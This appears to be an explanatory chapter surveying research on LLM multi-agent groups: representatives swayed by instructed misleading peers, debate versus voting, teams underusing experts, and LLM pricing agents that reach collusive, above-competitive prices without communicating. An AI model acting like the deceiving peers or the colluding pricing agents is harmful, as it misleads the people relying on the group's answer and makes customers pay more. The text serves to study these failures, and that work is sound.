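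In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave the final decision to a single agent, which they call the representative.

1. Five peers answer a multiple-choice question, and each gives a reason, normally one sentence long.
2. Some peers answer honestly. The rest have instructions to argue for a wrong option, which is the same for all of them.
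3. The representative reads the question and the five messages in random order. It knows the peers only by number.
4. The representative chooses an answer.

The table shows how often the representative was right on 300 exam questions in law, philosophy and history, each with ten options. The representative and its peers always ran on the same model.

| Misleading peers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
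|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 49% | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 49% | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% | 33% | 22% |
| 4 | 32% | 21% | 19% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 12% | 1% |

One or two misleading peers lowered accuracy only a little, and most of the loss came once they outnumbered the honest ones. With five misleading peers, Gemma 3 scored far below the 10% expected from random guessing. Confusion alone would not push accuracy that low, so the model must have been adopting the peers' answer.

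These losses don't prove over-reliance. The representative's instructions were to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", with no warning that some might mislead. An agent that assumed its peers were honest and independent would have good reason to follow five that agreed.

Questions with a short passage containing the answer are a better test, because the representative can check the answer itself. On such questions about gender from BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT-4o was right 93% of the time with five honest peers, 91% with two misleading ones, 66% with three and 39% with five. In one passage, a witness says that a man threw a bottle at a bartender who had refused to serve him. A Qwen2.5-14B representative answered that nobody could determine who started the fight, and gave the majority's view as one of its reasons.

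Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the problem. In one test, the representative was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and the misleading peers ran on GPT-4o. The representative's accuracy on the same questions fell from 94% to 58% as the number of misleading peers rose from zero to five.

### Apparent expertise, length, style and confidence

Ko and colleagues varied the misleading peers' apparent expertise by changing the model behind them. They never told the representative which model wrote a message, so any effect had to come from the message itself. These are the representative's scores on all the BBQ questions when it had three misleading peers.

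| Model behind the misleading peers | Qwen2.5-7B decides | Qwen2.5-14B decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 72.4% |

Both representatives did worse when the larger Qwen model was misleading them instead of the smaller one. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen2.5-14B representative was misled more by copies of itself than by the stronger GPT-4o. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model finds arguments in its own family's style more persuasive. A more capable model may also mislead by seeming more expert or by writing a more convincing case for the wrong answer, and the experiment cannot separate the two. With only one misleading peer, the choice of model for that peer hardly affected Qwen2.5-14B on these questions.

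The length of a misleading message mattered mostly when the question's passage contained the answer. Ko and colleagues had a single misleading peer write anything from one sentence to three paragraphs. On these questions, the longest version lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by about ten points, from 81% to 72% on gender and from 91% to 81% on race. Length made almost no difference when the passage didn't settle the answer and the right response was "unknown". On the exam questions, it lowered the same model's accuracy by less than two points in every subject group. Three paragraphs can also hold more arguments than one sentence, so even the ten-point loss may not be due to length alone. Padding a message without adding new claims would better isolate the effect of length.

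To test the effect of style, the researchers told three misleading peers to stress their credentials, argue from logic and evidence, or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made Qwen2.5-7B reliably easier to mislead, and on some questions it did slightly better than against plainly worded arguments. Qwen2.5-14B was more susceptible. Credentials and logic lowered its scores in every group of exam subjects. All three styles lowered its scores by up to seven points when a BBQ passage left the answer open, but had no effect when the passage contained the answer. A larger model may pick up more of the persuasive content in a message, though two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

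The experiment provides little evidence about confidence, the trait that Carichon and colleagues stress. Ko and colleagues instructed all the misleading peers to be persuasive, and never compared a confident version of a message with a hesitant one.

However, confidence may be a poor guide. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group Perspective Matters* that models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so a system that passes on only confident answers may spread errors. Confidence can still be useful if it is calibrated, meaning adjusted to match how often the agent is actually right. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison by Chen and colleagues (2024) of counting votes equally, by stated confidence, and by calibrated confidence. Calibrated confidence did slightly better than the other two.

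### Debate compared with voting

In Ko's experiment, one agent makes the decision and its peers never reply. In multi-agent debate, a common way to improve LLMs' answers, every agent can influence every other. A typical debate has four steps.

1. Several agents, often copies of one model, answer a question independently.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning and then answers again.
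3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

A debate therefore combines discussion with a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two by also taking a vote straight after step 1. They used five copies of a small model and seven tests, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table gives the average accuracy.

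| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Debate usually did better than a single agent, but voting without discussion did better still. With Qwen, voting scored 99% on the arithmetic test and two rounds of debate scored 76%, while the two methods tied at about 73% on the other six tests. With Llama, voting led by two to three points even when arithmetic was excluded.

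The version with a central agent comes closest to having a dominant member. In each round, one agent reads all the answers and writes the updated response, so its mistakes reach the whole group. This version was the worst method on average for both models, and worse than asking one agent alone.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each agent keeps a running count for each possible answer. The chance that an agent gives an answer equals that answer's share of the agent's total count. After every round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each time it sees that answer in the group, including its own response.

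Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time.

- On average, three of the five answers in a round are right. The count becomes 6 to 4, and the chance of being right stays at 60%.
- If all five happen to be right, the count becomes 8 to 2, and the chance rises to 80%.
- If all five happen to be wrong, the count becomes 3 to 7, and the chance falls to 30%.

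Lucky and unlucky rounds cancel out. Such a quantity is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value. In the experiments, too, the individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

This doesn't prove that debate is useless, because the model assumes that agents only count answers and ignore the arguments for them. If correct reasoning were more persuasive than incorrect reasoning, debate would tend to raise accuracy.

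The model helps explain why a vote can be less accurate after a discussion than before it. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Batra and colleagues observed the same loss of independence in three copies of a model, which came to count as barely more than one vote.

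Choi and colleagues found that agents did better when they deferred to the majority. In one variant, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, these rules raised Qwen's average accuracy from about 71% to 75% and 76%, respectively, though neither beat the plain vote. The majority of the first answers was more reliable than any one agent, so deferring to it kept later discussion from overturning right answers.

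Debate did better than voting on some tests. When the researchers gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the agents scored 84.2% on medical questions with two rounds of debate and 82.4% with voting.

### Whether teams use their best member

In a mixed team, three weak agents can outvote a strong one that has the right answer. This problem doesn't arise when the agents are copies of each other, because none is much better than the rest.

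In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) formed teams of four from models of very different ability, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on that question. They used 100 questions from each of five tests, including GPQA (advanced science), SimpleQA (short facts) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very difficult questions from many fields).

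| Method | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SimpleQA | HLE | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 83% | 73% | 44% | 14% | 61% |
| Discussion, expert not named | 86% | 76% | 51% | 28% | 63% |
| Discussion, expert named | 86% | 83% | 60% | 36% | 75% |
| Best single model | 86.5% | 78% | 52% | 29% | 73.5% |
| At least one member right | 91.8% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 47.5% | 79% |

Here discussion beat a plain vote on all five tests, most clearly on HLE, where it doubled the score. This suggests that voting works better than discussion for copies of the same model but can work poorly for a team whose members differ in ability.

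Teams that weren't told which member was the expert scored 6.3% to 41.1% below what they would have scored if they had known, on every question, which member was right. The paper concludes that teams fall this far short of their experts even when they know who the expert is, but the range doesn't come from runs in which they were told. Compared with the best single model, teams that weren't told scored at most two points lower on four tests and 10.5 points lower on MATH-500. Teams that were told beat the best single model on every test except MMLU-Pro.

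The researchers chose the expert in those teams separately for each question, by checking which members had answered it correctly. A real team would lack that help. It might know that one member is usually the best at mathematics, but not that this member is right about a particular problem.

The stronger evidence that teams waste expertise comes from exercises that psychologists designed for human groups. In one, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. One agent, the expert, gets the reasoning behind NASA's official ranking. The team's error is calculated by adding up how many places each item is from its position in NASA's ranking. If the expert alone would be 10 places off and the team is 18 off, the team's error is 80% larger.

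Telling teams which member was the expert made no detectable difference to their errors, although the prompts urged the others to defer. In the Moon exercise, teams' errors were 79% larger than the expert's when they weren't told and 82% larger when they were. In a similar exercise about a yacht fire, the figures were 56% and 59%. Human groups do match their expert once they know who it is, according to earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite. The LLM teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, so newer models might do better.

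Transcripts suggest that the teams compromised between the expert's view and those of the other agents. In one, the expert said a heating unit should stay low on the list because the spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

Averaging also explains why larger teams did worse relative to their expert. Suppose an expert correctly ranks an item 13th and everyone else ranks it 5th. If each member's view counts equally, a team of two puts it 9th, a team of four 7th and a team of eight 6th.

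On the Moon exercise and one of the other two, teams that proposed more compromises made larger errors, and teams whose members yielded to the expert made smaller ones. These are correlations, so a third factor, such as an expert that explained itself badly, could have caused both the compromises and the errors.

The same habit partly protects a team against a bad member. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, performance hardly fell. In these teams a lone member, good or bad, had too little influence to dominate. The danger for an expert among weaker colleagues is therefore that the team will give its views too little weight, rather than the dominance Carichon and colleagues describe.

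### How a committed minority can change a convention

A minority that loses every vote may still win if agents meet in pairs, again and again, and nobody ever counts the votes. Researchers study this with the naming game:

1. Two agents from a large population meet at random.
2. Each chooses a name for the same object without seeing the other's choice.
3. They score if the names match and lose out if they don't.
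4. Each remembers what happened in its recent encounters and chooses its next name accordingly.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had LLM agents play a naming game. The populations settled on a shared name, although no agent could see the whole group. A population could also develop a collective preference for certain names even when its individual agents had shown none. The researchers then added committed agents that always used a name other than the shared one, whatever their partners did. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the population switched to their name.

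A simplified calculation shows why the size of the minority matters so much. Suppose all agents use name A except a committed minority that always uses B. Each ordinary agent chooses whichever name most of its last five partners used.

If 10% of the population is committed to B, an ordinary agent has less than a 1% chance that at least three of its last five partners used B. A few agents switch, B's share settles at about 11%, and the existing convention remains. If 20% is committed, the chance is nearly 6%. Each agent that switches makes B more common, which makes others more likely to switch. B's share rises to 25%, 28%, then 31%, passes half on the eighth step, and eventually reaches 100%. The committed share needed for B to take over is between 16% and 17%.

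The tipping point depends on how agents use their memory. If each agent copied its last partner, even a tiny committed minority would eventually win, because nothing would pull the others back to name A. Agents that gave more weight to a long history, or that preferred A to begin with, would need a larger minority to move them. A threshold measured for one model may therefore not hold for another.

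The game has no correct name, and an agent scores only by matching its partner, so switching to the name others use is a good strategy, not over-reliance. This becomes dangerous when a population settles more serious matters the same way, such as which supplier to trust. A few agents that never change their choice could then sway many that respond to experience.

### Does discussion make views more extreme?

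Carichon and colleagues also claim that groups drift towards the views of strong leaders and grow more extreme. Psychologists use the term group polarisation for the second effect, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already leaned. For example, people who think a plan slightly risky before a meeting might come out thinking it reckless.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They had six models judge moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. A lone agent rated an action's acceptability once, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and gave its reasons. A group discussed the dilemma for six rounds to try to reach a consensus, and then each member gave a final rating in private.

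Groups were more willing than lone agents to accept harming one person to benefit several in what psychologists call personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone to their death to save five people. In these dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for groups as for lone agents. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Groups and lone agents did not differ significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that would kill one person and save five.

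Agents can become more accepting of an action without becoming more extreme. In one printed discussion, two agents considered a dilemma in which an enemy doctor forces a parent to choose which of two children he will experiment on, and will take both if the parent refuses. The first agent rated making the choice 2, the other replied with 3, and they moved through 4 before settling on 5. The scale's midpoint is 4, so the pair crossed from disapproval to mild approval and ended up closer to the middle than it began, whereas polarisation would have moved it from 2 towards 1.

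The study shows that discussion can move a group's moral judgements in a consistent direction. It provides weak evidence that views become more extreme. It provides no evidence that groups follow a strong leader, because all the members were copies of the same model with equal standing.

The comparison also doesn't establish that the other agents caused the shift, because the lone agents answered once while the groups had six rounds to reconsider. Hao and colleagues found that many agents change their answers when simply asked to think again, so a lone agent given six rounds might have shifted too. Keshmirian and colleagues attribute part of the shift to greater impartiality between people, but this explanation is doubtful because five of their six model-by-model estimates for impartiality are negative.

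### Remedies and what they cost

Developers could hide who wrote each message, so that no agent gains influence from its name or reputation. This is easy to do, but other sources of influence remain. Ko's representatives knew their peers only by number, and the majority still swayed them.

Hiding identities can also keep agents from deferring when they should. In Pappu's mixed teams, naming the expert raised scores by 7 to 12 points on four of the five tests. Those gains are an upper limit because of how the researchers picked the expert, but a team that hides its members' records loses whatever part of the gains it could have had.

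The harm may be greatest when members hold different facts. In another of Pappu's exercises, each agent had private information about one of four candidates for student president, and the team had to combine it all to find the best ranking. The team's error was 66% larger than the expert baseline when nobody said who knew what, and 17% larger when every agent knew who had which information. The 17% gap could be due to chance. A vote without discussion would not help such a team, because no member could work out the answer alone.

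A more selective remedy keeps the discussion and the vote but overrules the majority when it looks unreliable. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three agents from different companies on 1,754 questions. The agents ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the outvoted agent was right on 175 of those (25.5%). The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. A system that sided with the outvoted agent in exactly those 175 cases would be right on 84.3%.

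They are hard to recognise. When He and colleagues asked an LLM to read the debates and decide, it overturned more right answers than wrong ones, leaving the system worse off than if it had not intervened. They attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters.

Their own method uses a conventional statistical classifier that looks at 22 features of a debate, such as whether the outvoted agent kept its position throughout, whether it brought in new arguments, and whether agents in the majority merely endorsed one another. The classifier estimates the chance that the minority is right, and the system overrules the majority only when that estimate exceeds a set threshold. Of the reversals that changed whether the answer was correct, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer, a net gain of about 62 correct answers per 100 such reversals.

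This interferes less with warranted deference than telling every agent to be more independent. The agents can still learn from one another, and He and colleagues set the threshold so that at least 95% of correct majority decisions would stand. However, they chose the threshold separately for each test to get the best result, which may make the method look better than it is. The classifier also relies partly on LLM judgement, because GPT-4o supplied some of the 22 features by rating the quality of the arguments. A system that rewards stubbornness and new arguments could also be misled by an agent that has learned to display both.

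Developers can also control which messages each agent sees. In the system that Wu and colleagues propose, a program compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning after each round, and a trained controller decides which peers' messages each agent will see next. A second controller adjusts how much randomness each agent uses in its next answer. Training rewards both controllers when the group's final answer is right. Wu and colleagues report that the system is more accurate than existing debate methods and uses less computation.

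Reducing the number of connections alone does not seem to be enough. Choi and colleagues also tested a debate in which each agent saw only some of its peers. After two rounds, it scored 73.3% with Qwen and 69.9% with Llama, almost the same as when each agent saw all of them. Any larger gain has to come from choosing which agents to connect.

That choice could prevent warranted deference. The controller is given how similar two agents' answers are, not which one is correct, so it could cut an agent off from the only peer with the right answer. Training should discourage this on questions like those used in training. But training requires many questions with known answers, and a decision such as a family's choice between two hotels has no known correct answer.

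## What counts as collusion

Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms outsiders whom the agents' competition or independence was meant to protect. Developers want the agents in a team to cooperate, but cooperation between competing sellers can cost their customers money.

Cooperation and collusion can consist of the same behaviour. In Borah's common-pool game, groups of equal agents kept the pool going by taking about $15 each a month, although any agent could have earned more that month by taking more. Four sellers who all keep their prices high are also giving up a short-term gain and relying on the others to do the same. But the sellers' customers pay more, whereas nobody outside Borah's game lost anything.

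The difference between cooperation and collusion is sometimes only a matter of degree. Suppose four boats fish the same lake and each limits its catch. A limit that keeps the fish from dying out also helps buyers, who will still have fish to buy next year. If the boats cut their catch further just to raise the price, they are colluding. Someone watching only the boats would see the crews catching less than they could in both cases.

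Cooperation can harm outsiders without being collusive. If two kettle shops share a delivery van and pass the savings on to customers, a third shop may lose business. But competition between shops exists to protect customers, not other shops, so sharing the van is not collusion.

### Why sellers undercut one another

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market that shows what sellers gain from high prices and why they are tempted to cut them. Four sellers set their prices at the same time in each period. Each item costs a seller 1.00 in arbitrary units of money. The products differ slightly, so a seller that charges a little more than the others keeps some of its customers.

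1. Each seller gets a score that rises as its price falls: score = e^((2 − price) ÷ 0.25).
2. Its share of customers is its score divided by the sum of all four scores plus 1. The extra 1 represents the option of buying nothing.
3. Its profit for the period is its share multiplied by (price − 1).

The Nash price is the price at which no seller could gain in a single period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit.

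| | All charge the Nash price | All charge the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Each seller's share of customers | 24.6% | 19.1% |
| Customers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% |
| Each seller's profit | 0.082 | 0.201 |

Economists treat the Nash price as the competitive level, even though it is a third above cost here. At the monopoly price, customers who still buy pay 54% more than the Nash price, and almost a quarter of customers buy nothing.

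If all four sellers charge 2.05, each has a score of about 0.81. A seller who cuts its price to 1.61 raises its score to 4.76 and its share to 58%. Its profit rises from 0.201 to 0.355, while each rival's falls to about 0.10. This is roughly the best cut, since a price of 1.50 would attract more customers but earn only 0.34. The other sellers have the same incentive to cut, so in a market that lasted one period, sellers who reasoned this way would all end up at 1.33.

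### How patience can keep prices high

When the market repeats, sellers can react to what the others did before. Suppose each seller charges 2.05 until somebody undercuts, and charges 1.33 from then on. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. The threat to charge 1.33 is credible because, once the others do, no seller can do better than charge 1.33 too.

Whether the threat works depends on the sellers' discount factor, the measure of patience that Liang and Xu gave their negotiating agents. Each period of delay multiplies a profit's value by the discount factor, δ, so a profit of 1 in every period is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A seller can therefore compare two totals:

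- keeping the high price: monopoly profit ÷ (1 − δ)
- undercutting once: deviation profit + δ × Nash profit ÷ (1 − δ)

Here the deviation profit is the 0.355 that the seller earns in the period when it undercuts. Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that the seller does at least as well by keeping the high price if

δ ≥ (deviation profit − monopoly profit) ÷ (deviation profit − Nash profit)

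In this market, the threshold is (0.355 − 0.201) ÷ (0.355 − 0.082), or about 0.56. A seller with a discount factor of 0.5 gets 0.40 by keeping the high price and 0.44 by undercutting, so it undercuts. At 0.9, it gets 2.0 by keeping the price and about 1.1 by undercutting.

The threshold changes with the market:

- With fewer sellers, each has less to gain by taking customers from the others. In the two-seller market that Lee adapted, the threshold is about 0.40, according to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*.
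- A less ambitious price is easier to maintain. If the four sellers aim for 1.70 instead of 2.05, the threshold falls to 0.33. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the threshold also rises with the target price in a simplified two-seller model.
- Undercutting is more tempting if the others may not notice. By the formula in the same paper, the threshold for a price of 2.05 rises from 0.56 to 0.72 if sellers detect a cut only half the time.

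Sellers who change prices often meet this condition easily. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a seller who reprices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999. Patience makes high prices possible but doesn't guarantee them, because even very patient sellers can stay at 1.33 if they never settle on a higher price. High prices also require that the sellers not know when the market will end. If they know which period is last, they all undercut in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by undercutting in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

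### Three definitions

"Collusion" among pricing agents may mean only that their prices are above the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the term in this broad sense. Keppo and colleagues defend focusing on prices because high prices harm consumers regardless of the reasoning behind them, and because researchers cannot fully trace how an LLM reaches a decision.

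Many economists also require reward and punishment. On this definition, which Calvano and colleagues take from the economist Joseph Harrington, sellers collude if they keep prices high because each expects to do better that way than by undercutting the others. Such collusion is explicit if the agents state an agreement to one another, and tacit if each agent's expectations of how the others will react are enough to sustain it, as when sellers follow a grim trigger strategy without exchanging messages.

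In law, collusion usually depends on whether competitors made an agreement. Calvano and colleagues note that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, so tacit collusion may escape it even if customers pay just as much as they would under an explicit agreement.

The definitions can disagree in either direction:

| Case | Prices above the competitive level | Reward and punishment | Agreement |
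|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers promise one another to charge 2.05, but all charge 1.33 | No | No | Yes |
| Sellers follow a grim trigger strategy at 2.05 without communicating | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two agents copy a high price that a trade magazine recommends | Yes | No | No |
| Sellers charge too much because they never tried a lower price | Yes | No | No |
| Copies of one model all choose 2.05 without reacting to one another | Yes | No | No |

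The last three cases get the same answers but have different causes. The agents that copy the magazine would keep doing so even if one of them cut its price, so neither faces a threat of punishment. If sellers copy one another's prices instead, their copying can punish a price cut even if they don't intend it to. In the four-seller market, a seller who cut its price to 1.61 would earn 0.355 for one period. Once the others matched the cut, each seller would earn about 0.145, less than the 0.201 it earned before.

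Sellers who overprice by mistake could safely earn more by charging less, so one seller trying a lower price may be enough to end the high prices. According to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2019), sceptics reason that if overpricing is only a failure to learn, it should fade as AI improves. Overpricing sustained by reward and punishment could instead increase, because more capable agents may be better at predicting how rivals will react.

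Copies of an agent can make a mistake together that separate sellers would be less likely to make. Suppose the two kettle shops from the opening section run identical agents that happen to charge the same price each week, sometimes $28 and sometimes $30. Each shop earns $400 when both charge $28 and $500 when both charge $30, so each agent concludes that $30 is better. Neither discovers that its shop would earn $800 by charging $28 while the other charged $30. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes research in which correlated experiments like these led to high prices.

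Copies could also choose the high price deliberately, without making a mistake or responding to a threat. An agent that knows its rival is a copy might expect it to make the same choice, and so prefer $30 to $28.

If several firms buy their pricing software from one developer, the similarity may also come from an agreement between people rather than agents. Harrington (2024) proposes a test for whether the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the software. If they did, the average price among adopters should rise with the number of adopters, whereas if they decided independently, it should not depend on that number.

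### The collusion index

Researchers often summarise a market with a collusion index, which is the share of the gap between Nash profit and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

collusion index = (average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

If all four sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.163. The index is (0.163 − 0.082) ÷ (0.201 − 0.082), or about 0.68. The sellers get more than two thirds of the possible gain even though their price is about halfway between 1.33 and 2.05.

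A low index can mean either that the sellers are competing or that their prices are so high that they reduce the sellers' own profits, so the index is safe to interpret only alongside the prices. If all four sellers charge 3.00, so few customers buy that each seller earns only 0.034, and the index is −0.40. An index of zero could mean that everyone charges 1.33 or about 2.71. Lee saw some groups of LLM sellers stay at 3.00 and describe this as a cooperative outcome.

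A high index shows that the sellers earn more than they would at the Nash price, but it doesn't show whether a threat of punishment keeps prices up.

### Testing for punishment

Calvano and colleagues, who introduced this index to the study of pricing algorithms, also devised a test for punishment. Their sellers were programs that used Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error, rather than LLM agents.

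A Q-learning seller keeps a table of estimates, each for the long-run profit from charging a particular price in a particular situation. In the main experiment there were two sellers and 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. This made 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the seller updates the estimate for the price it just charged:

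new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight new experience gets. The sellers began by choosing prices at random, then increasingly chose whichever price had the highest estimate. They were not instructed to collude and had no way to communicate.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. Sellers often needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a strategy. Their index then averaged 0.85 in the main two-seller setting, 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

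To find out why neither seller undercut, the researchers intervened after the sellers had settled:

1. They forced one seller to cut its price for one period, to the price that would earn it the most in that period.
2. They let both sellers return to their learned strategies.
3. They compared the first seller's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

The other seller usually cut its price in response, and the two then gradually returned to their earlier prices. In one common case, both sellers had been charging 1.78. After the forced cut, the other seller lowered its price to about 1.54, and the seller that had cut first lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit. Across the sessions, the cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

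The researchers also made punishment impossible or irrelevant. Sellers with no memory of past prices could not punish, and earned only slightly more than the Nash profit. When sellers had a discount factor of 0.35, too low for future losses to outweigh the gain from undercutting, the index fell to 0.16. Both results suggest the high prices depended on the sellers' reactions to each other.

### The objection from poor exploration

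A learning seller can also charge too much because it stopped experimenting too early. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that apparent collusion may come from imperfect exploration, not from sophisticated algorithms. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, add that more sophisticated algorithms might even increase competition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports a finding that Q-learning sellers did not collude when they experimented enough at random. It also notes the lack of much evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

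Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* by separating genuine collusion, which depends on reward and punishment, from spurious collusion, in which sellers miss a chance to earn more. They compared two ways of exploring prices in a market where a unit cost 1 and the monopoly price was 2. In one, sellers tried prices at random. In the other, called optimistic initialisation, sellers started with estimates of what each price would earn that were far too high. When a seller tried a price and earned less than estimated, it lowered that estimate and moved on to another price whose estimate was still high.

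Sellers without memory can't punish, so any high prices they charge must be spurious. With random exploration, these sellers almost always ended up at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. They settled on much higher prices with optimistic initialisation, so the objection is right about some algorithms. Calvano and colleagues conclude from the random-exploration result that the patient sellers with memory in their original experiment learned to collude genuinely.

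Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the original two-seller market, stopped all learning and repeated the forced price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the earlier study. They then ran further tests, three of which bear most directly on whether punishment keeps prices high.

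When one seller was forced to raise its price instead of cutting it, the other still responded with a lower price in 960 pairs, as Epivent and Lambin had found. A seller trying to protect high prices has little reason to punish a rival for raising its price. Calvano and colleagues answer that a grim trigger strategy also reacts to a price rise, but they agree that it is puzzling that sellers would learn this by trial and error.

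Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired sellers with partners from other training runs, and a price-based version of the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The sellers had evidently learned to keep prices high with one particular partner, not with sellers in general.

Finally, they calculated each seller's best plan against its partner's fixed strategy, allowing the seller to change its price as often as it liked. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the strategy the seller had learned. So the partner's reaction made a single price cut unprofitable, but a seller that planned several moves ahead could still have gained. On this account, prices stayed high because no seller found the better plan.

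This seems to contradict the original study, which found that about half the pairs were in equilibrium, meaning neither seller could do better given the other's strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the original study checked only single changes from the sellers' usual prices, while a longer plan can lead to situations that the study did not check. Training may also explain part of the gap, but in five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

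Both teams find prices above the competitive level and reactions that make simple undercutting unprofitable. The later results cast doubt on whether those reactions would deter a seller that can plan ahead. A forced price cut is still a useful test for LLM sellers, but testers should also try a forced price increase, a new partner and deviations that last several periods.

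## Pricing agents that cannot communicate

A shop that reprices daily would need centuries to train a Q-learning seller like those of Calvano and colleagues, but an LLM agent can read a table of recent prices and choose a plausible price on its first day. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was the first paper to show that LLM sellers also arrive at high prices. The sellers in its experiments did so within 300 periods.

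### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Each period had three steps.

1. Each agent reads its unit cost, its own sales and profits, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, and the notes it wrote in the previous period.
2. It explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price.
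3. The market works out what each seller sold. The agents never see the formula for demand.

The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit. They could not exchange messages, and the prompt did not mention cooperation or that the rival was also a program.

The researchers compared two prompts that differed by a few lines. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the Nash price. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit equivalent to a collusion index of about 0.55. The profitability prompt led to significantly higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level.

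Agents given the prompt that led to higher prices already knew that a lower price sells more, and said so when the researchers asked. The extra lines therefore changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in GPT-4o, whose prices approached the monopoly level with one prompt but were only modestly above the Nash price with a prompt that stressed competition.

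GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so their exact prices are now mostly of historical interest, but the effect has persisted through at least one large improvement in the models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, using the prompt that had produced higher prices. The average price was 1.79. If both sellers charged exactly that, their collusion index would be about 0.89.

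### Fear of price wars

Nearly all mentions of a price war in GPT-4's notes described it as something to avoid. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. They deleted the agent's other notes in both cases, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

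The worry about price wars therefore raises prices by only about a twentieth of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

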